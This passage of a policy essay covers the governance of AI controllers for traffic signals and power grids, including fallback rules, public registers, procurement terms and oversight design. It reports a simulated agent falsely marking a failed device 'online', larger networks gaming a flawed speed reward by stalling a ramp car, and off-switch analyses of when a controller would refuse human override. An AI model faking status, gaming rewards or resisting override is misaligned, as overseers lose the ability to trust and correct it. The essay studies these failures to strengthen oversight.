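The Senate passed the bill 37–0, but it never became law. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists it as "Hold in committee", without a reason. In *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026), the county association RCRC treats bills held at that hearing as effectively dead.

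### Federal guidance on fallback

The US government has published detailed advice on fallback but has not required anyone to follow it. The advice is in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Operational technology means the systems that run physical equipment. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, led the work with partners in five other countries, and the NSA (2025) announced the document on 3 December 2025.

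The agencies advise operators to ensure that every process using AI can revert to ordinary automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before they switch back. They also advise keeping staff practised at working without AI, so that someone remembers how to operate the equipment manually. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

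| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Shutdown or fallback |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 | People must be able to stop the system in a safe state |
| Montana's original bill | Replaced before passage | Return to human control, with a tested fallback |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | In force | None required |
| California's SB 833 | Held in committee | Human approval or periodic review, but no explicit fallback |
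| Federal guidance | Voluntary | Return to ordinary automation or manual control |

A utility can ignore the guidance, but NERC's mandatory standards still require grid operators to keep the system reliable whatever software they use. The guidance mentions automated traffic flow as an example of technology that can hurt people, so it applies to traffic signals. But it uses "safety" to mean only physical safety, so a city could follow all of it and never measure how long people wait to cross the street.

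### What public registers list

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Helsinki and Amsterdam launched theirs in September 2020, and *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) described them as possibly the first in the world. At first, Helsinki listed chatbots and a library system, while Amsterdam listed software for parking control, sorting residents' reports and finding illegal holiday rentals. Neither initially included traffic signals or utilities. The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* reported that each entry covered the system's data, operating logic and governance.

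Traffic lights have since appeared in the Netherlands' national register. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI)*, Amsterdam describes smart signals that it has stopped using. It rates them "low impact" and says they can prioritize certain traffic flows, but doesn't name the flows. The field for an impact assessment is blank. In the register's *Traffic information system*, Amsterdam also gives a "low impact" rating to a system that it still uses to control barriers and collect traffic data.

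Dutch authorities classify smart traffic signals differently. One authority's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Intelligent Traffic Control Installation (iVRI) at traffic lights*, lists its signals as a "High-Risk AI-system" and reports a data protection assessment. Other authorities register theirs under "Impactful algorithms" or "Other algorithms". The Commission's example of a high-risk traffic system closely resembles these signals, so "low impact" seems too lenient a label for signals run by a critical entity.

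A register would be more useful if it stated each system's objective in terms residents could check. For a traffic signal, the register could list the weight given to each kind of traveller, the longest wait the settings allow, and last month's average wait for pedestrians and for drivers. A data protection assessment cannot replace this information, because a signal that protects everyone's privacy can still make pedestrians wait 80 seconds.

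It isn't clear that many residents use these registers. The authorities could publish how often people open each entry and how many questions or changes followed. Even an entry that few people read could help a journalist or a campaign group such as the one in Seattle.

### What suppliers can keep secret

Suppliers protect their software as a trade secret, which broadly means information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Montana's Act does not change trade secret law. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to study these systems. *FairSCOSCA*, for example, had to rely on reconstructions of SCOOT and SCATS based on published descriptions.

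A supplier has a fair claim to keep its method of finding good signal timings secret, but a much weaker claim to withhold what the city asked the software to optimize. The weight given to pedestrian delay is a policy decision, and a competitor would learn little of commercial value from it. Australia's electricity market still works even though the grid operator publishes its penalty prices.

Security is sometimes a better reason for secrecy. A utility shouldn't publish a map of the circuits that supply hospitals. But it could publish the rules for protecting a circuit and, after a shortage, how long each neighbourhood went without power.

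### What a purchasing contract can require

A city doesn't have to wait for a new law, since it can set conditions when it buys a system. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC recommends asking suppliers to:

- explain what AI their product contains and where it runs
- warn the operator if they discover that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action
- accept limits on how they use the operator's data
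- let the operator switch AI features on or off under agreed conditions

These terms would give the operator control over the software, but they wouldn't help anyone find out whom it serves badly. A city should add a right to see, change and publish every weight. It should also require the system to record waits for each group of travellers, and it should let independent researchers test the software on the city's own data. If a junction has no sensor to detect waiting pedestrians, the contract should require either one or a regular count on the street.

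An operator can also write the EU's high-risk standards into a contract, whether or not the law applies to it. The European Commission points out that a critical entity can do this without revealing its status. A small town could ask for the same protections but may have too little bargaining power to get them alone. Several towns buying together would have more and could share the cost of checking that the supplier complies.

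A city has the most leverage before it signs a contract, while suppliers are still competing. Louisville's school district gave up that advantage when it hired AlphaRoute without competitive bidding. Once engineers have installed detectors and learned a supplier's software, replacing it becomes expensive, and the supplier can charge heavily for a report on pedestrian waits that it might have included for free before the contract was signed.

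## What changes with more capable AI controllers?

A city can ask for the weights in an adaptive signal system because engineers wrote them down. Some newer controllers instead learn their timings by trial and error in a simulator. Others use language models, which follow instructions in ordinary language. In late 2026, most of the newer AI systems that changed real traffic lights were being tested at single junctions, while those in grid control rooms advised staff.

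### Which systems act and which only advise

The City of Moreton Bay, a council north of Brisbane, planned to give an AI system direct control of the traffic signals at one junction in the suburb of Petrie during 2026. Ordinary Australian signals give green to fixed groups of movements in a set order. According to City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026), the new hardware handles each movement separately, and new sensors will distinguish cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. The council also plans to shorten the all-red pause when the junction is empty. That saves drivers time, but it relies on the sensors detecting a slow walker still in the road.

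WhichCar reported that the supplier is the Austrian company SWARCO, whose system already runs in Denmark. Man of Many reported a cost of $170,000 and a trial from September 2026 to 2029, followed by a planned $15 million corridor.

Moreton Bay's system can favour buses or cyclists, but in its announcement the council mostly promises motorists shorter waits. In *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, Mirjalili (2026) asks who should go first when a queue of cars, a full school bus and children on foot all reach a junction at 8:30 a.m. He argues that cities should settle their public goals before they turn to the technology. South Australia announced its own AI traffic trials that month and said that delay costs the state more than $33,000 for every 5,000 motorists who wait 20 minutes (South Australian Government, *Smart technology trial to save commuters time and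 money*, 2026). That is about $20 per hour of waiting. The figure covers only motorists, though the state could price waiting time at pedestrian crossings in the same way.

An AI controller ran one busy junction in San Anselmo, California, in real time. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports about 30% less time spent in traffic, at a cost to the town of 30 cents an hour, or roughly $2,600 a year. At that price, even a town with no signal engineer can buy such a controller and may accept whatever objective the supplier chose.

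Controllers trained by reinforcement learning have mostly stayed in simulators. In *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reduced average delay per vehicle, the usual measure, by 4.9% to 19.9% in a simulation of a corridor in Coral Gables, Florida. Few such controllers are used on real streets, according to *Traffic-R1* (2025), partly because a controller trained on one city's traffic does badly in another and partly because engineers can't see how it decides. In that paper, Zou, Yang and colleagues propose a small language model that can explain its choices and run on a phone-class chip, though they also trained it in a simulator.

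Grid operators have gone further with AI that advises. California's grid operator, CAISO, uses language-model agents, programs that carry out several steps towards a goal, to review requests to take plants and lines out of service. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that CAISO receives more than 700 requests a day across much of the western US, and that reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. The agents analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Staff see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. (Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which supplies the system.)

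On those figures, analysts spend about three and a half minutes on each request. If the agents cut that to 30 seconds, the staff would still have the final say but much less time to notice what the agents missed. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the first measure of success in the earlier pilot was time saved. Time saved is easy to count, but it doesn't measure missed problems.

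US national laboratories are building similar advisers. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes agents that help operators run grid studies, and *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a tool for interpreting alarms, which runs on the operator's own computers. The security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC would probably approve of this limited role, since they advise in their guidance on AI in physical equipment that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions."

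### Does stronger optimization make a bad objective worse?

A more capable controller finds better ways to raise its score. The omitted-quantity theorem gives conditions under which raising a score that leaves something out eventually does harm. The theorem doesn't show whether real training raises scores far enough to cause that harm.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in simulators, using networks that are tiny by today's standards. In one task, cars from a ramp merged onto a busy motorway. Software trained by reinforcement learning set the acceleration of some cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The aim was to keep the average journey time short, but the software was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars.

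Smaller networks let the ramp car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join:

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car waits an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of motorway cars | 90 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Speed of ramp car | 60 km/h | 0 while it waits |
| Average speed | 89 km/h | 95 km/h |
| Average time to travel 10 km | 6.8 minutes | 8.9 minutes |

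In this example, stopping the car raises the score but makes the average journey two minutes longer. The reward counts the stopped car, but a car can't go slower than zero, so the stopped car lowers the average speed by the same amount whether it waits a minute or a day.

Minnesota's ramp-meter engineers made a similar mistake without any machine learning when they judged the meters by motorway traffic and disregarded waits on the ramps. Pan and colleagues also tested a proxy closer to Minnesota's, measuring speed only near the merge, and larger networks again did worse on the real aim. Minnesota's engineers, however, knew they were holding cars back and could defend that choice. In the simulation, nobody had chosen to block the ramp, and nothing in the smaller networks' behaviour suggested that larger ones would.

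Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed reward functions across traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. In five of them, larger networks did worse on the intended goal, and in four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. A city could therefore run a successful trial with one version of a controller and get very different behaviour from the next. The city should test a major upgrade as if it were a new system.

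The other four rewards did no such harm. For example, under-penalizing hard acceleration didn't make the traffic controller worse as it grew. In the video game, a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible also raised the ordinary score, because skilful players passed more checkpoints. Greater capability does harm when the easiest way to raise the reward conflicts with the real aim, and people can't always tell beforehand whether it will. The proxy reward and performance on the real aim rose and fell together in most tasks, including some where optimizing the proxy did harm.

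Better sensors didn't reliably help either. When the epidemic controller got more test results, it scored about the same on its own reward and slightly worse on the real aim, which included the political damage from restrictions. The reward ignored that damage, so more information about infections didn't help the controller reduce it.

The researchers also tried to detect bad controllers by comparing their actions with those of a smaller controller that people had checked. On the average-speed task, their three detectors ranked a bad controller as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Measuring how long the ramp car waited would have worked better than any of the three detectors.

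### What later work adds

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple account of why some proxies are harmless and others aren't. It writes the measured score as a mixture:

score = α × true quality + (1 − α) × an irrelevant feature

Here α is the share of the score, from 0 to 1, that reflects what people want. Suppose α is 0.5. Timing plan A satisfies 80% of travellers and lacks the irrelevant feature, so it scores 0.4. Plan B satisfies 40% and has the feature in full, so it scores 0.7. A controller that chose at random would satisfy 60% of travellers on average, while one that optimized hard enough to choose B 95% of the time would satisfy 42%. If plan A had the feature instead, the same optimizer would nearly always choose A and satisfy almost 80% of travellers.

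*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) reports a related trade-off in an experiment with current language models. The researchers gave nine models control of a simulated home before, during and after a power cut. The home could draw on an electric car's battery. The models had to power critical equipment, such as a breathing machine, while saving enough charge for the household to evacuate. The researchers then used a program to rewrite the models' instructions to improve their results.

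Under the new instructions, six of the nine models saved more of the battery and supplied less of the critical demand. The largest change was in Qwen3.8-27b, one of the best performers. The share of critical demand it met fell from 84% to 62%, while the average charge left in the car rose from 20% to 28%, below the 30% the household needed to evacuate. With no warning of the power cut, the model met 47% of critical demand, down from 75%, and left the car with 16% charge.

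The researchers measured both critical demand and the battery, so this differs from the failure that Pan and colleagues found. They don't report how the optimizer weighed one against the other, which matters a great deal to someone who sleeps with a breathing machine. The home was simulated, and the optimizer changed the models' instructions rather than the models themselves. More capable models often did better. After the power came back, Qwen3.8-27b fixed 94% of the faults, while the weakest model fixed 20%.

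### Can a capable controller notice whom it leaves out?

Much of the harm in earlier systems came from poor information. Cameras with image-recognition software can now count pedestrians, which a push button can't do. At Manly Wharf in Sydney, where 800 ferries a week bring crowds to one crossing, infrared cameras detect a surge of people and the signals give longer or more frequent walk time. NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports that risk fell by more than 30%. Transport for NSW is working on a version that measures the size of a waiting group and extends the walk signal to suit.

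Seattle tried and failed to get this working in the University District, so the technology has improved, or at least has now been connected properly. It still helps people in proportion to their number, so one old woman at a quiet crossing will never count as a surge. To help her, a city has to configure the software to detect slow walkers as well as crowds.

Software might also work out aims that nobody wrote down. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) points out that people often specify a bad objective because they misunderstand what the software can do. For example, someone who assumes that every car will merge sees no harm in rewarding average speed. The paper's method uses likely misunderstandings like this one to choose questions for the user and recover what they meant. In the ramp task, a useful question would be whether holding one car for an hour is acceptable. A language model also starts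 with general knowledge that the small networks of 2022 lacked, including that people don't want to wait an hour on a ramp.

Software that asks the person who set its objective addresses much of the worry about crude proxies. It does less for a group the objective leaves out, because it doesn't ask that group. If software had asked Minnesota's ramp-meter engineers whether a 20-minute wait was acceptable, they might well have said yes, though the drivers on the ramp would have disagreed.

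### Would the controller accept an override?

SCOOT doesn't resist being switched off, because it has no representation of operators. A system that can plan around people might predict that an override would lower its score. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such a system would do better by leaving its off switch enabled.

The game has one machine and one human. The machine can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. It aims to produce the most value for the human, but it isn't sure how valuable the action is.

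Suppose a signal controller has found a new timing plan. It assigns a 60% chance that the plan will save people 100 hours a day, and a 40% chance that it will cost them 100 hours, perhaps because the sensors miss some pedestrians. Its options are worth:

- acting immediately: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 hours
- switching itself off: 0 hours
- deferring to an engineer who always knows whether the plan is good: 0.6 × 100 = 60 hours

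The engineer blocks the plan whenever it would do harm, so deferring is worth 40 hours more than acting. The gain shrinks if the controller is more confident or the engineer makes mistakes:

| Controller's confidence in the plan | Engineer never wrong | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +40 | +30 | +10 |
| 90% | +10 | 0 | −20 |
| 99% | +1 | −9 | −29 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, and the controller's confidence p is at least 50%, the gain from deferring to an engineer with error rate e is 100 × (1 − p − e). Deferring helps only if the engineer's error rate is lower than 1 − p, the controller's estimated chance of being wrong.

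Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a machine whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain = σ² × (how strongly the human's approval tracks the true value) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess)

A controller gains more from letting a human switch it off when it is less certain of an action's value, which means a larger variance σ². The gain is smaller when the human's approvals have little to do with that value. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, where it would be foolish to offer the toddler an off switch.

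Large potential harms can make deferring worthwhile even for a confident controller. If the bad outcome meant a loss of 5,000 hours instead of 100, a controller that was 99% confident would still gain 35 hours by deferring to an engineer who is wrong 10% of the time. This holds only if the controller counts that harm. A controller that is certain only vehicle delay matters has no uncertainty about pedestrians for an engineer to resolve, and any engineer who might stop a good plan for drivers only lowers its expected score. Leaving pedestrians out of the objective therefore both produces the bad plan and removes the controller's reason to let someone block it.

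Later papers relax the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of machine beliefs and human errors, and finds that the best choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) confirm that the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. They also consider the drawbacks of communicating, which matter for traffic signals. If waiting for an answer causes 20 hours of delay, a controller that is 90% confident should act even if the engineer is never wrong.

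*The Oversight Game* (2025) models a machine that chooses between acting and asking over many steps. It asks because of the rewards it has learned, without any built-in uncertainty about what humans want. This setup is probably closer to how companies train AI agents. A city would therefore have to test whether its controller defers, because nobody could deduce that from the design.

The numbers are a good reason to make a controller unsure of its objective, but not to let it decide when to accept an override. A controller that followed the mathematics would often refuse people like the bail judges discussed earlier, most of whom overruled their algorithm badly, and it would sometimes be right to refuse. But its estimate of its own reliability may also be wrong, especially about people its sensors miss. The panel that lets a police officer change the lights by hand is useful partly because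 it works regardless of what the software has calculated.

The game also gives switching off a value of zero. That assumption suits a junction whose traffic signals can fall back on a timer, but not a power grid with nothing to replace its dispatch software.

### Whose switch is it?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left a second human to future work. Shared infrastructure has thousands of them, and they want different things.

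A traffic plan might save drivers 100 hours a day but delay pedestrians by 60. An operator whose screen shows vehicle delay would approve it, and residents who walk to the shops would block it. Both judge their own interests correctly. The plan has a net gain of 40 hours if every hour counts the same, but a net loss of 20 if the city counts pedestrians' hours double. The controller could not determine the right weight even from a year of data on every crossing, because the city has to choose it.

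Sometimes the city may have no settled view. Benavoli and colleagues extend their game to people who cannot rank two outcomes, and many transport committees are in that position. If the machine asks such people for approval, their answer may reflect only how it worded the question.

A vote doesn't always settle the matter either. Suppose the operator, the residents and the legislature rank three plans:

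| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Main road | Buses | Pedestrians |
| Residents | Pedestrians | Main road | Buses |
| Legislature | Buses | Pedestrians | Main road |

Two of the three prefer the main-road plan to the bus plan, two prefer the bus plan to the pedestrian plan, and two prefer the pedestrian plan to the main-road plan. Whichever plan the controller adopts, a majority prefers another. If the controller compares two plans and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the comparisons decides the result.

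The law ranks these three, and a controller should follow that ranking instead of working out its own compromise. Minnesota's legislature could overrule the transport department, and New Jersey's transport commissioner could overrule Leonia. But the ranking can be in dispute. A system told to obey the government would have had trouble at the Campbell coal plant, where Michigan's regulators and the federal energy secretary disagreed and even a court ruling didn't end the dispute.

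The people in such a dispute need different powers because they act at different speeds. An operator must be able to stop the controller immediately, but that override should expire unless a higher body confirms it, so that nobody can keep renewing it alone, as the energy secretary did at Campbell. A legislature or city council should set the objective, and can take months to do so. Residents can't approve signal changes one at a time, so they need a guaranteed minimum that neither the operator nor the software can reduce, and a body that must answer their complaints.

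This arrangement would make a capable controller less flexible. If it finds a plan that everyone would accept but that breaks the residents' minimum on one street, it should propose the change to the council. Delaying a good plan by a few weeks is reasonable, since the residents would otherwise have to trust the software's estimate of what they would accept.

### Which earlier safeguards still work

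The arrangements in earlier sections worked with controllers that people could mostly understand and, if necessary, replace. Some rely on that more than others:

| Arrangement | Needs slow action? | Needs a legible objective? | Needs staff who can run the system by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's override | Yes | Yes, to know when to step in | Yes |
| Trial shutdown | No | No | Yes, unless there is an automatic fallback |
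| Logged interventions | Yes, if people are to read the log | Partly | No |
| Independent monitor | No | Yes, or the right to test the software | No |
| Hard limit | No | No | No |
| Guaranteed minimum | No | No | No |

A trial shutdown doesn't require knowing how a controller works internally, so it works as well on a language model as on a ramp meter. A city could run an AI signal in alternate weeks and measure how long everyone waits, including pedestrians. It would have to repeat the test after each major upgrade and keep its fallback timings up to date, since fixed plans become less suitable as traffic changes.

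Logs work less well for more capable controllers, partly because they can contain too many decisions for a person to review. A person can read the few orders a day that California's operators issue outside the market, while the network of 100 adaptive signals in the earlier example would produce 288,000 entries a day. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce even where regulators require one. A city could fully log every human override and every time the controller reaches a limit, and check a random sample of the rest.

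An independent monitor also has trouble checking an objective it can't read. California's market monitor can compare a forecast with an operator's adjustment because both are in megawatts. A language model might be instructed only to "keep traffic moving safely", and its behaviour would also depend on its training. Tests in 2026 found that the most capable AI models were becoming harder to monitor. A monitor can still record who waits and for how long, and it could ask the supplier to run the controller on cases the monitor has chosen.

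Hard limits, including guaranteed minimums for particular people, keep working best as controllers become more capable. A rule that no car may wait more than four minutes would have released the car on the ramp in Pan and colleagues' study, however large the network. Such a limit protects people even if no one understands how the controller decides, though someone still has to set it at the right level.

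Limits also need a measurement that the controller can't alter. In the smart-home experiment, gpt-5-mini couldn't get a television plug to reconnect, so it sent a message marking the plug as "online" and then treated that status as proof of the repair. A traffic signal controller with the same access could report a short wait at a crossing where people were still standing. The timer that enforces a pedestrian's maximum wait should therefore be a separate device that reads its own sensor and can change the lights itself. Similarly, Germany's 4.2 kW minimum for heat pumps and chargers would be safest if the household's equipment refused any command to go below it.

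An operator's override depends on all three conditions, and staff who can run the system are the easiest to lose without noticing. CAISO's analysts can check the agents' work today because they spent years reviewing requests themselves, but people hired next year may never have done it. CAISO could have its staff review one day's requests each month without seeing the agents' results, then compare the two. That would take about 40 hours of analysts' time, keep them in practice, and show how often the agents miss something a person would catch.
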